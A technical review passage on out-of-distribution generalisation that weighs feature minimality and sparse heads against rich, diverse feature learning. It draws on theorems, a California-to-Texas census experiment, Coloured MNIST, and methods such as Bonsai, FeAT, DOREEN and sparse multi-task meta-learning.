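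Most methods in this literature limit the features a head uses from a backbone. The theorem can apply to them if the backbone's outputs are treated as the input features and the backbone does not depend on the sample used to train the head. Whether $D'_A=D_A$ is plausible then depends on the kind of shift. For example, a different laboratory stain that changes the colour of an entire tissue image could shift the distribution of nearly every feature the backbone computes, so there may be no small set of features on which the two hospitals match.

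### Partial overlap

Test data seldom match training data exactly, even on a few features. Aaronson and colleagues therefore measure partial overlap with the weight ratio,

$$\rho_{D,D'}(\varepsilon)\;=\;\inf_{E:\ \Pr_{D'}[E]\,\ge\,\varepsilon}\ \frac{\Pr_{D}[E]}{\Pr_{D'}[E]},$$

where $E$ ranges over all events. A ratio of 0.1 means that some event makes up at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test data but is ten times rarer in training. If the ratio on the features in $A$ is at least $r$, the guarantee survives with $r\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$ in the sample size, which means roughly $1/r$ times as many examples. The reasoning is short. A rule that disagrees with $f$ on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test data must disagree with it on at least $r\varepsilon$ of the training distribution, so a large enough training sample will expose it.

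Suppose the only feature in $A$ is whether a person lives in a rural area, and rural people make up 5% of the training data and 50% of the test data. The ratio is 0.1, so the learner needs about ten times as much data. If the training data contains no rural people, the ratio is 0 and there is no guarantee. But if rural people make up only 3% of the test data and $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the ratio is 1, because even a rule that is wrong about every rural person stays within the permitted error.

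The ratio depends on which distribution the learner trains on. With a single feature and a tolerance of 10%, training on a uniform distribution between 0 and 5 and testing on an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 gives a ratio of about 0.20. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.04, because the exponential distribution seldom produces values near 5. The learner would need roughly five times the data in the first case and 23 times in the second.

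More data can therefore compensate for a change in frequencies, but not for a value that never occurs in training. The pixel is always red in training, so the ratio on any set containing it is 0 once yellow pixels are common enough in the test data. The only protection the theorem offers in this case is to use a rule that ignores the pixel, and the argument for few features is strongest here.

### Labels that no sparse rule fits

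So far the argument has assumed that some $k$-sparse rule labels every example correctly in both domains. Aaronson and colleagues also prove an agnostic bound, meaning one without this assumption. Let $\mathrm{opt}$ be the lowest error that any $k$-sparse rule has on the training distribution. Let $\lambda$ be the lowest sum of training error and test error that any single $k$-sparse rule achieves, and call that rule $f^*$. If $h$ has the lowest error on a large enough training sample, then

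$$\mathrm{err}_{D'}(h)\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{opt}+\lambda}{r}+\varepsilon,$$

where $r$ is now a lower limit on the weight ratio for the features of $h$ and $f^*$. The necessary sample grows with $1/(r^2\varepsilon^2)$, which is much faster than before.

The bound is loose. Suppose the same sparse rule is the best available in both domains, with an error of 12% in training and 13% in testing, so $\mathrm{opt}$ is 0.12 and $\lambda$ is 0.25. Even with perfect overlap, the bound is 37%, nearly three times the rule's test error. With $r=0.5$ it is 74%, which is worse than guessing.

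The bound is uninformative on Coloured MNIST, where a spurious feature is the best predictor in training. Suppose a learner can use only one of two bits, the digit class or the colour. Over the two training domains together, colour gives the wrong label 15% of the time and the digit class 25%. The learner therefore picks colour, and is wrong 90% of the time in the test domain. The one-feature limit does harm here because it excludes the digit class. The digit class has the lowest combined error across training and test, 25% plus 25%, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. The weight ratio on the two bits is about 0.46. The bound is therefore $(0.15+0.50)/0.46$, or about 1.4, which is higher than any possible error rate.

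### Subspace juntas

A linear re-coding can change how many coordinates a rule needs, so Aaronson and colleagues also prove their result for subspace juntas. A $k$-subspace junta is a rule of the form $f(x)=g(Wx)$, where $W$ is a $k \times n$ matrix and $g$ maps $k$ numbers to a label. It may use every coordinate, but only through $k$ weighted sums. For example, on the re-coded features $(s+b,\ b)$, the rule that outputs $s$ needs both coordinates but is still a 1-subspace junta, with $W=(1,-1)$.

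The transfer half of the proof hardly changes. $A$ is now the subspace spanned by the rows of the two rules' matrices, which has at most $2k$ dimensions, and inputs projected onto $A$ must have the same distribution in training and testing. Projecting an input onto $A$ does not change its product with either matrix, so the same chain of equalities holds.

The sample size causes more difficulty. There are infinitely many matrices $W$, so the argument about a union of $n^k$ classes no longer works. The VC dimension is infinite if $g$ may be any function, and it can still be infinite if $g$ is fixed. The paper shows this with a wave function $g$, where $g(z)$ is 1 if the integer part of $z$ is odd and 0 otherwise. The rules are $g(w\cdot x)$ for every vector $w$ of length 1. Suppose the points $(2,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(8,0)$ should get the labels 1, 0 and 1. Read as binary digits after the point,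 these labels give 0.101, which is 0.625 in decimal. If the first entry of $w$ is 0.625, the products $w\cdot x$ are 1.25, 2.5 and 5. Their integer parts are 1, 2 and 5, so the rule outputs 1, 0 and 1. Longer lists of such points need only more digits, so a class built on one fixed function can fit any labels on a list of any length.

Aaronson and colleagues get a finite bound by requiring $g$ to combine at most $t$ polynomial thresholds of degree at most $\ell$ in a fixed way. This covers classifiers made from networks with ReLU units (which output either zero or their input). The VC dimension is then at most

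$$2\left(kn+t\binom{k+\ell}{\ell}\right)\log\bigl(12t(\ell+1)\bigr).$$

The term that depends on the number of features rises from $k\log n$ to $kn$. For $k=1$ and 711 features, it rises from about 7 to 711. This increase is unavoidable because 1-subspace juntas with a threshold for $g$ include every linear classifier on $n$ features, and those have a VC dimension of $n$ even without a constant term.

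This also limits how much subspace juntas can contribute to the dispute about minimality. A linear head that separates two classes is a 1-subspace junta whether it uses one of the backbone's features or all of them. The definition is robust to linear re-codings because it does not distinguish sparse linear heads from dense ones, which most experiments on minimality compare. For such heads, the theorem reduces to the condition that the joint distribution of the learned head's score and the true head's score is the same in both domains, and sparsity is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

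### From California to Texas

The paper's one experiment tests whether sparsity helps on real data. The task is to predict from census answers whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year. Aaronson and colleagues trained on 81,451 people in California and tested on 58,797 in Texas, using the 2024 American Community Survey. They obtained the data through Folktables, a software package that *Retiring Adult* (2021) introduced and that defines five standard prediction tasks. They pooled the features of all five tasks, except income itself, for a total of 29. They turned each categorical feature into yes/no columns, one per category, and kept only people in California's 30 most common occupations so that occupation would not produce hundreds of columns. This gave 711 columns, 287 of them from the ten features that Folktables assigns to the income task.

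The model was logistic regression, a linear classifier, with an L1 penalty. The experimenters tried 17 penalty strengths, each with five random splits of the Californian data into training and validation sets. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high earners and on everyone else. A column is active if its weight is non-zero. Selected results follow, with the gaps calculated by subtraction.

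| Active columns (mean) | California validation | Texas | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 82.45% | 81.72% | 0.73 |
| 41.8 | 86.29% | 85.44% | 0.85 |
| 75.2 | 87.42% | 86.67% | 0.75 |
| 101.6 | 87.54% | 86.81% | 0.73 |
| 164.0 | 87.62% | 86.79% | 0.83 |
| 310.8 | 87.72% | 86.54% | 1.18 |
| 449.2 | 87.73% | 86.24% | 1.49 |
| 603.6 | 87.72% | 85.42% | 2.30 |
| 671.8 | 87.67% | 82.89% | 4.78 |
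| 700.6 | 87.65% | 79.00% | 8.65 |
| 701.8 | 87.63% | 77.29% | 10.34 |

Accuracy in Texas peaks at about 101 columns and is more than nine points lower at about 702. Accuracy in California barely changes over the same range. A researcher who looked only at Californian data would miss the drop, as we would expect if the argument for minimality is correct.

The upper half of the table fits the argument less well. If every additional feature exposed a model to more shift, the gap between the states should shrink as the model uses fewer columns. But the gap stays between 0.7 and 0.9 points at all ten penalty strengths that leave between 8 and 164 columns. Going below 100 columns lowers accuracy by about the same amount in both states, so using very few columns brings no benefit, even though using nearly all of them does harm.

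The peak is also broad, with accuracy in Texas staying within 0.4 points of its maximum from 64 columns to 311. A model near the peak can be chosen without any data from Texas. The models with the best Californian validation score use about 449 columns and reach 86.2% in Texas, 0.6 points below the peak. A common convention is to choose the sparsest model whose validation score is within one standard error of the best. Here, this selects the models with about 311 columns, which reach 86.5% in Texas. Ordinary tuning thus recovers most of the benefit, and a mild preference for fewer columns adds a little more. The large losses occur when the penalty is so weak that it has almost no effect.

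Those losses may have little to do with the number of columns. An L1 penalty also shrinks the weights that it does not set to zero, so a stronger penalty changes both the number of active columns and the size of their weights. The last two rows of the table partly separate these effects, because the number of active columns is nearly the same (700.6 and 701.8) but accuracy in Texas differs by 1.7 points. Accuracy falls nine and a half points from its peak, and more than eight of those points are lost after the model already uses 604 columns. A direct test would refit the model without a penalty on each set of selected columns, or shrink the weights with a squared penalty, which would keep all 711 columns active.

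The choice of features may explain part of the drop. *Retiring Adult* lists the state code among the features of two of the five tasks, so it is in the pool. Everyone in the training data lives in California, so the code is constant there, much like the red pixel, and a weight on it has the same effect as a change in the model's constant term. In Texas the code is different, so the same weight shifts every prediction. A strong penalty keeps this weight small, but a very weak one barely constrains it.

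The pool also includes codes for the areas where a person lives and works. A residential code identifies a place only in combination with the state, so the same number can mean unrelated places in California and Texas. The experimenters kept the Californian columns and filled in zeros for Texans wherever a category did not occur in Texas. Area codes probably account for about half of the 711 columns, because the other features outside the income task have fewer than 70 categories between them, counting numerical ones such as travel time as one column each. Anyone who knew what the area codes meant would have removed them before training a model for another state. A penalty that discards them is useful, but its success with them is weak evidence about features whose meaning stays the same across domains.

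Another feature in the pool, the ratio of income to the poverty line, is close to the quantity the model has to predict. That makes the task unusually easy for a sparse model, and may be why eight columns are enough for 82% accuracy.

Aaronson and colleagues claim only that the experiment illustrates an association between sparsity and performance in a new domain. To connect it with the theorem, they measured how much each column's distribution differs between the two states, and found that the largest difference among the active columns rises at around 100 columns, near the peak in Texas. Adding a column to a set can never lower the set's largest difference, so some of this rise would occur whichever columns the model added. The theorem's condition also concerns the joint distribution of the features that the learned and true rules use, rather than each column's distribution separately,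 and nobody knows which features determine income. The five repetitions use different splits of the Californian data but the same Texans, so they don't show how the result would vary across other pairs of states.

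## When the smallest set of features is the wrong one

The columns that hurt the model in Texas had added almost nothing to accuracy in California, so an L1 penalty could remove them with little loss of accuracy there. But when the feature that will fail in the new domain is the best predictor in training, the penalty keeps it and removes the others. Critics of minimality add that dropping core features reduces accuracy even when there is no misleading cue. Both objections have led researchers to a rival principle of learning many diverse features.

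### Colour outlasts shape

In the Coloured MNIST data of Arjovsky and colleagues, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in the pooled training data, and shape does so 75% of the time. A learner limited to one feature therefore uses colour, and its accuracy is only 10% in the test domain.

An L1 penalty gives the same result gradually. Code the digit class $d$, the colour $c$ and the label $y$ as $-1$ or $1$, and minimise

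$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,(y-w_d d-w_c c)^2+\lambda\,(|w_d|+|w_c|)$$

on the pooled training data. The label's correlation is 0.5 with the digit class and 0.7 with the colour, and the correlation between the two features is 0.35. Without a penalty, the best weights are 0.29 for the digit class and 0.60 for colour. Both shrink as $\lambda$ grows. The digit's weight reaches zero when $\lambda$ is about 0.39, and the colour's weight only when it is 0.70. No strength of penalty keeps the digit and drops the colour.

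Removing the penalty does not help either, because colour still has the larger weight and determines every prediction. Having more core features would help. If the images had five independent core features, each right 75% of the time, the best weights in training would let any four that agreed outvote colour. The model would then score about 67% in the test domain. A majority vote of the five without colour would score about 90% in every domain, but training would not select it, because adding colour raises training accuracy to 93%.

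### Simplicity bias

Neural networks often learn a shortcut even when nothing explicitly limits which features they use. Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to rely on the simplest features that solve its training task, even when more complex features in the input would be more robust.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many linear pieces a classifier needs to best predict the class from that feature alone. In one of its synthetic datasets, a single threshold separates the classes along one coordinate, while the classes alternate in five bands along several others. Randomising the simplest feature after training reduced the AUC (a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect) to 0.5, whereas randomising all the complex features together left it at 1.0. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent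 networks, and increasing the number of complex features made no difference.

Experiments like this need artificial data because the experimenter has to define the features beforehand. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and show that it occurs in them.

The bias is weaker when the shortcut is imperfect. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on strings of bits. In one experiment, the label was the parity of ten core bits, meaning whether the number of negative bits was even or odd. The shortcut was the parity of four other bits, a simpler feature that also uses fewer inputs and agreed with the label 90% of the time. Any nine of the ten core bits carry no information about the parity of all ten, so a learner limited to between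 four and nine bits cannot exceed the shortcut's 90% accuracy.

Without such a limit, and with an endless supply of new examples, the networks eventually learned the core feature, even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time. In the banded dataset, by contrast, the simplest feature was enough for a perfect score, so there were no errors left from which the network could learn other features. An imperfect shortcut mainly delayed learning of the core feature. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, and so did stronger ones once their agreement with the label passed a threshold. When data were limited, slower learning led to worse final performance.

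### What a discarded core feature is worth

The objection about accuracy needs no shortcut. Take three core features, each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. A model that uses one of them scores 70%. A majority vote of all three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.784.$$

A limit of one feature therefore costs 8.4 points in every domain, including the training domains. Five such features would give 83.7%.

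The vote also protects against failure. If one of the three features becomes no better than a coin toss in a new domain, the majority still scores 70%, while a model that relies on that feature alone drops to 50%. A shift is more likely to break at least one of three features than to break a single one, but each failure does less damage. Let $p$ be the probability that a feature is right in a new domain, averaged over the domains where it works and those where it fails. If the features also fail independently, the majority is right with probability $3p^2-2p^3$. This is higher than $p$ when $p$ is between one half and one, and lower when $p$ is between zero and one half.

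Adding features therefore helps if each is still right more often than not, and hurts if they tend to reverse. If three independent features behaved like the colour in Coloured MNIST, each would be right 10% of the time, but their majority vote would be right only 2.8% of the time. The benefit of adding features also depends on their failing independently, because a majority vote offers no protection if a new tissue stain disables all three at once.

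### Making a network learn what it missed

A network has to learn several features before it can combine them, and simplicity bias hinders this learning. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) train a set of similar models on the same data and penalise them when their input gradients align. An input gradient measures how a prediction responds to small changes in each part of the input, so the penalty pushes the models to fit the data in different ways.

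Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, use the errors of one network to decide what the next should learn. Their algorithm, which they also call Bonsai, works as follows:

1. Train a network by ERM and divide the training data into the examples it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network from scratch to minimise the loss on whichever group has the higher loss.
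3. Divide the data again according to the new network's errors, add the resulting groups to the old ones, and repeat for a chosen number of rounds.
4. Train a single backbone with one linear head per earlier network, so that each head reproduces the predictions of its network.

On Coloured MNIST, the first network classifies mainly by colour, so colour predicts the label correctly for nearly all of one group and incorrectly for nearly all of the other. Shape predicts it correctly for about 75% of each. The second network therefore has to learn shape to do well on the worse group.

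Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou froze the resulting backbone and trained heads on it with six methods that penalise differences between domains. The heads scored between 68% and 70% in the test domain, close to the 72.1% of a network trained without colour. The same methods scored between 44% and 54% when used to train whole networks from random weights. A head trained by ERM on the frozen Bonsai backbone scored only 35.6%, although shape was available to it. The researchers chose settings using test accuracy, so these are best-case figures.

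They also tested a method designed to avoid the easiest feature and use the second-easiest. It scored 70.9% on Coloured MNIST, but only 51.0% on a version where shape predicts the training labels better than colour does. IRMv1 on a frozen Bonsai backbone scored 80.3% on that version. Preferring complex features is therefore no safer as a general rule than preferring simple ones.

The evidence from real data is mixed. On Camelyon17, with settings chosen on data from the training hospitals, ERM averaged 66.6% accuracy at the test hospital. A new head on a frozen two-round Bonsai backbone averaged 78.2%, and the standard deviation across runs fell from 9.8 points to 2.6. Training the head with IRMv1 or two other invariance penalties gave almost the same accuracy as training it with ERM, so the gain came from the features. A third round lowered accuracy to 72.9%. The network from that round scored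 61.8% by itself, and the fixed-size backbone had to represent its weaker features as well.

A later comparison did not reproduce the improvement. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, obtained 74.0% on Camelyon17 with Bonsai followed by ERM, and 74.3% with ERM throughout. This may be because they used a different training schedule, but if the gain depends on the schedule, the original 12-point improvement is weaker evidence for rich features than it appears.

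### Keeping old features while adding new ones

Chen and colleagues argue that methods such as IRMv1 depend on features that ordinary training (ERM) has already learned. They analysed a small convolutional network on images that contain one core and one spurious feature. ERM learns both, and learns the spurious one faster if it is more strongly correlated with the label. IRMv1 learns neither if it starts from random weights with a strong penalty. After enough ERM training, a step of IRMv1 strengthens the core feature and weakens the spurious one. But if ERM has barely learned the core feature, IRMv1 weakens both.

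Their remedy, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), builds a single backbone over several rounds. As in Bonsai, examples the current model misclassifies form groups for learning new features. Examples it classifies correctly form groups for retaining old ones. Each round trains a new head and the shared backbone to reduce the largest loss among the misclassified groups. A second term in the objective keeps the earlier heads accurate on the examples they got right, which discourages the backbone from overwriting the features those heads use. The final head is the average of the heads from all rounds.

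On Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 scored 59.8% with a frozen ERM backbone and 70.6% with a frozen FeAT backbone. Part of this gap comes from freezing the ERM backbone. When IRMv1 could keep training that backbone, as is common practice, it scored 67.3%, about three points below its score with the frozen FeAT backbone.

The number of rounds mattered far more. Test accuracy was 11.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 10.1% after three, while training accuracy was 85.1%, 71.9% and 84.9%. A researcher who chose by training accuracy would have stopped at the wrong point. The third round probably relearned colour, which matches the label for most of the training images that a shape-based model gets wrong. Chen and colleagues detect the problem without test data by measuring the earlier heads' accuracy on the examples those heads were meant to retain. It fell from 88.1% after the second round to 43.8%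 after the third.

On Camelyon17, FeAT with an ordinary head averaged 77.8% accuracy, 3.5 points more than ERM in the same study. On CivilComments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 55.5% to 68.1%. Much of that gain is available without richer features, since Group DRO on an ordinary backbone reached 69.5%. Adding FeAT to Group DRO raised this to 71.3%. On a satellite image dataset, FeAT with an ordinary head did slightly worse than ERM.

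### Diversifying the spurious features

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose keeping the spurious features and adding more. In their example, two models classify dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other the fur. For a dog with brown fur standing on grass, the background model gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, because grass suggests a cow. The fur model gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6, because brown fur suggests a camel. Both models are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which correctly puts dog first. Averaging helps because the models share the core feature, while their spurious features lead to different mistakes.

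Their theory describes two models that share no features, each with two core features and three spurious ones. In the new domain, each spurious feature loses its link to the label with probability $p$ and then points to one of three classes at random. With $p=1$, their formulas give an accuracy of 88.9% for each model and 95.2% for the average of the two models. Counting the cases directly gives a lower accuracy for the single models. Of the 27 equally likely combinations, two have all three spurious features pointing to the same wrong class, and six produce a tie. If half the ties are broken incorrectly, each model's accuracy is 81.5%, so averaging helps more than the formulas suggest.

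To test the idea, Lin and colleagues made images of ten digit classes with 32 coloured patches, all linked to the label in training. At $p=0.70$, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% separately and 78.6% when averaged. At $p=0.90$, they scored 26.0% and 26.6% separately and only 29.3% when averaged. Averaging reduced the failure but did not prevent it, whereas the patches would not have affected a model that used only the digit. With one patch instead of 32, averaging helped little because both networks had learned the same spurious feature.

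The same explanation may apply to larger models. WiSE-FT averages the weights of a pretrained model with those of the same model after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). Lin and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, which they fine-tuned on ImageNet. Across five altered or newly collected versions of the ImageNet test set, CLIP's average accuracy was 58.1% before fine-tuning and 53.8% after it, while WiSE-FT reached 63.0%. Preventing the fine-tuned model from becoming overconfident raised this to 64.9%. In some cases the averaged model was right where both original models were wrong, as with the dog on grass. Heatmaps of the image regions each model used support the explanation but do not exclude others.

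The theory assumes that spurious features become random in the new domain. In Coloured MNIST, colour's correlation with the label reverses instead, and averaging any number of networks that rely on colour leaves the prediction unchanged. Even within their own setting, Lin and colleagues find that the average can be worse than the better model if one model has learned five core features and the other none.

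### Penalising similar features

Bonsai and FeAT both need misclassified examples to learn from. Leng, Chen and colleagues prove in *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* that FeAT adds nothing to ERM when the first network already fits the training data almost perfectly. This happens when the training data contain a very strong shortcut, which is also when additional features would be most useful.

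Their 2026 method, DOREEN, trains two or more networks at once, each with its own ERM loss, and penalises similarity between features within a network or across networks. It then joins the networks' feature vectors into one. The method does not depend on errors. They call one backbone richer than another if its informative features include all of the other's and at least one more. A feature is informative if it predicts the training labels well enough on its own, so colour counts towards richness as well as shape.

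The table gives test accuracy on frozen backbones for ordinary Coloured MNIST and for a version with an extreme shortcut. An "ERM head" is a head whose weights were learned by ordinary training.

| Backbone | Coloured MNIST, ERM head | Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 head | Extreme shortcut, ERM head | Extreme shortcut, IRMv1 head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.4% | 59.8% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Bonsai | 11.2% | 70.3% | not reported | not reported |
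| FeAT | 17.3% | 70.6% | 9.9% | 48.9% |
| DOREEN | 17.7% | 69.2% | 18.6% | 56.2% |

With an ERM head, every backbone scores far below the 50% expected from guessing. Richer features help only when the head's training favours shape. DOREEN does best with the extreme shortcut, as intended, but its 56.2% is still close to chance.

On Camelyon17, Group DRO scored 81.7% with DOREEN, 80.4% with FeAT and 76.1% with an ERM backbone. The standard deviations were between three and seven points, so the order of DOREEN and FeAT is uncertain. Most of the figures for the older methods are identical to those of Chen and colleagues, which suggests that Leng and colleagues reused them.

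### Features with no connection to the label

The unwanted features discussed so far all predict the label in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Contamination* that networks can also learn background features that are uncorrelated with the label, and that these features can cause failure in a new domain.

In their model, core features predict the label perfectly, and background features vary independently of it. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, many of which come to respond almost only to one class during training. For example, a unit might be active on 90% of the examples from its own class and 10% of those from the other, while a background feature has an average strength of 0.5 in both classes. Examples from the unit's own class then increase its weight on the background feature by an amount proportional to $0.9\times0.5=0.45$, and examples from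 the other class decrease it by an amount proportional to $0.1\times0.5=0.05$. The weight therefore grows, even though the background feature is independent of the class. In a linear network every unit responds to every example, so the increases and decreases are equal and cancel.

The same unit therefore learns a mixture of core and background features. This is harmless while the background stays as it was in training. In the new domain, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues make every background feature negative, which lowers the unit's input and may switch it off, removing the core signal too. They prove that the error approaches zero on the training distribution but stays substantial in the new domain, even with weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. The proof covers only two-layer networks and a severe shift, though simulations with other activation functions and training algorithms showed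 the same mixing.

This result supports minimality as a goal, because the background features add risk without improving accuracy. It also shows why a sparse head may not achieve that goal. If a unit computes $\max(0,\ \text{shape}+0.5\times\text{background})$, a head that uses only this unit has one active feature but still depends on the background, and dropping the unit would also remove the shape.

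Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a network could copy good features from another. They trained new networks to reproduce the feature vectors of CLIP and other robust pretrained models, then fitted linear heads to the copies. The copies performed about as well as the originals on the training distribution. On the altered ImageNet test sets, they closed only about half the robustness gap between standard models and the originals, and they did worse on two other benchmarks. The theory could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that the copies were trained to match the originals only on training images, which left their features on unfamiliar images unconstrained. The experiment shows that learning to imitate good features on training data isn't enough to match the originals' robustness, but it doesn't establish why.

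### Learn many features, use few

Supporters of minimality can accept that the smallest set of features is sometimes wrong and add a second criterion, such as agreement across domains. On Coloured MNIST, a learner that first discards features whose reliability varies between the training domains will use shape, even though shape is less accurate than colour on the training data. Methods that combine an information bottleneck with an invariance constraint apply both criteria.

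In this example, only shape passes the test of agreement, so minimality adds nothing. Minimality becomes useful when the training domains cannot expose an unreliable feature, such as a pixel that is red in every photograph. A limit on features can then exclude the pixel if the rule doesn't need it. Neither criterion helps if a shortcut is equally strong in all training domains and predicts better than the core features. If colour were right 85% of the time in both domains, it would pass the test of agreement and be more accurate than shape. Teney and colleagues argue more generally that generalising to new domains requires information beyond ordinary training examples, such as several domains or counterfactual examples.

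The practical methods are also less reliable than the criterion. Kamath and colleagues modified Coloured MNIST so that colour was the invariant feature and the digit was the unreliable one. IRMv1 failed more visibly in this version, although the abstract problem is the same, so its success depends partly on how the network processes each feature. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou started six methods from a network that already ignored colour, using the strongest penalty they had considered for each. With further training, the networks still moved back towards relying on colour.

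Another reply separates learning features from using them. In the method of Fumero and colleagues, the backbone learns many features and a sparse head selects a few for each task. This addresses the worry that minimality will stop a network from learning the core features. Experiments by Qiu and colleagues give the approach some support. Separate groups of units learned the core and spurious features, and the spurious features remained after the network had fully learned the core one. Refitting only the final layer on balanced data, in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label, improved robustness mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious units.

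Chen and colleagues' results on Camelyon17 suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the linear head. When they fitted a new head on a random split that included labelled images from the test hospital, accuracy was 95.1% with an ERM backbone and 95.3% with FeAT. ERM's original head, fitted only on the training hospitals, had scored 74.3% at the test hospital. Ordinary training had evidently produced features that work at the new hospital, but the original head used them poorly. However, the new head was fitted partly on labelled images from the test hospital, which domain generalisation does not allow.

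Sparsity does not supply this missing information. A sparse head fitted to pooled Coloured MNIST data would keep colour, for the same reason that the L1 penalty does. Sparsity can also discard too much, since a head limited to one of three useful core features scores 70% instead of 78.4%. The limit on the number of features has to be high enough to include the core features that improve accuracy, and someone has to choose it without looking at the test domain. Choosing the number of rounds in rich-feature methods poses the same problem, as the third rounds of Bonsai and FeAT show.

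Feature contamination is harder to deal with, because a head can drop a unit but cannot separate the features mixed inside it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest restricting training updates to the directions that contain core features, but how to find those directions is an open problem. They also conjecture that diverse pretraining leaves background features in the representation but arranges them linearly, which would make them easier to separate from the core ones. If so, a rich backbone would make a selective head more effective. The main tests of Bonsai, FeAT and DOREEN did not limit the number of features the head could use, so they do not settle whether a selective head should also be sparse.

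## Sparse heads trained across many tasks

Fumero and colleagues limit how many features each head can use while the backbone is still being trained. When a backbone serves one unrestricted head, training puts little pressure on it to represent different properties of an image separately, because the head can recombine whatever features it receives. The pressure is greater when the backbone serves many heads that can each use only a few features. If a head's task depends on an animal's shape but the feature it receives mixes shape with background, the head has to use a second feature to cancel the background. The hope is that training will therefore produce one feature per property, so that a head can leave out the background without losing the shape.

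Such a representation is disentangled. Researchers call the underlying properties, such as an object's shape, size and position, factors of variation. Training has to find these factors without labels that identify them.

### One round of training

Each round has four steps. The sizes are those of the experiments on real data.

1. Draw a batch of small classification tasks from the training data. Each task has five classes, or all of them if the dataset has five or fewer, with 25 labelled examples in a support set and 15 others in a query set.
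2. Hold the backbone fixed and fit a linear head to each task's support set, with one penalty for using many features and another for using features that the other tasks don't use.
3. Run the query examples through the backbone and the fitted heads, and measure the loss.
4. Adjust the backbone to lower that loss, allowing for the fact that a different backbone would have led to different heads.

Write $w_{t,c,m}$ for the weight that the head for task $t$ gives to feature $m$ when it scores class $c$. With $T$ tasks of $C$ classes, the heads minimise

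$$\frac1T\sum_{t}L_t^{\text{support}}+\frac{\alpha}{TC}\sum_{t,c,m}|w_{t,c,m}|+\beta\,H(s),\qquad s_m=\frac{\sum_{t,c}|w_{t,c,m}|}{\sum_{t,c,m'}|w_{t,c,m'}|},$$

and the backbone minimises the average query loss,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}L_t^{\text{query}}.$$

Each $L$ is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the right class. The term with $\alpha$ is an L1 penalty. The term with $\beta$ is the entropy of the shares $s_m$, the fraction of all the heads' weight that falls on each feature $m$. Neither penalty appears in the backbone's objective, but both affect the backbone indirectly, because its loss is low only if heads fitted under the penalties still predict the query labels.

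### Two tasks and three features

Suppose two yes/no tasks both depend on shape, and each head has a single output. Features 1 and 2 are identical copies of shape, and feature 3 is the background.

| Solution | Head A | Head B | Shares | Average L1 cost | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks use one copy | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 bits |
| Each task uses its own copy | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | 1 | 1 bit |
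| Both tasks spread over both copies | (½, ½, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | 1 | 1 bit |

All three solutions make the same predictions and have the same L1 penalty. Only the entropy term favours the one in which the tasks share a single copy. It also makes the penalty on a feature in one head depend on which features the other heads in the batch use.

The entropy term penalises a feature that a task needs as much as it penalises a wasteful copy. If feature 2 were the object's size, and the second task depended on size, the second row would be the correct solution, but its entropy would still be 1 bit. A large enough $\beta$ therefore makes unrelated tasks use the same features, as happened in the experiments described below.

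Fumero and colleagues describe the shares as normalised, but their formula divides each one by $TC$ a second time, so the printed shares add up to $1/(TC)$ instead of 1. This error does not change which solution the penalty prefers, because with $K=TC$ the printed penalty equals $(H(s)+\log K)/K$, which rises and falls with $H(s)$. In the example, where $K$ is 2, the penalties become 0.5 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. The error does change the penalty's strength. With 20 tasks of five classes, the same $\beta$ would have a hundredth of the effect, so anyone who reimplements the method needs to know which version the reported values of $\beta$ belong to.

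Both penalties also depend on the scale of the features. Lachapelle and colleagues, whose method is closely related, point out that a backbone can multiply its features by a constant while the heads divide their weights by it. This leaves the predictions unchanged but can make the L1 penalty arbitrarily small, so they recommend normalising the features. Rescaling every feature equally doesn't change the entropy term, but enlarging just one feature lowers its share, although the heads rely on it as much as before.

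### Training the backbone through the heads

The fourth step is the hardest to compute. A change to the backbone alters the features of the query examples. It also alters the features of the support examples, and so the heads fitted to them. With $\theta$ for the backbone's weights and $w^*$ for the fitted heads, the gradient of the query loss is

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial w^*}\,\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}.$$

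Ordinary backpropagation supplies everything except $dw^*/d\theta$. One could find it by backpropagating through every step of the fitting, but this is slow when there are many steps, and the gradients may fade along the way. Implicit differentiation uses only the end point. Let $J$ be the heads' objective. Its slope in $w$ is zero at the optimum, and it must stay zero as $\theta$ changes and the optimum moves. Where $J$ is smooth, this gives

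$$\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial w^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial w\,\partial\theta}.$$

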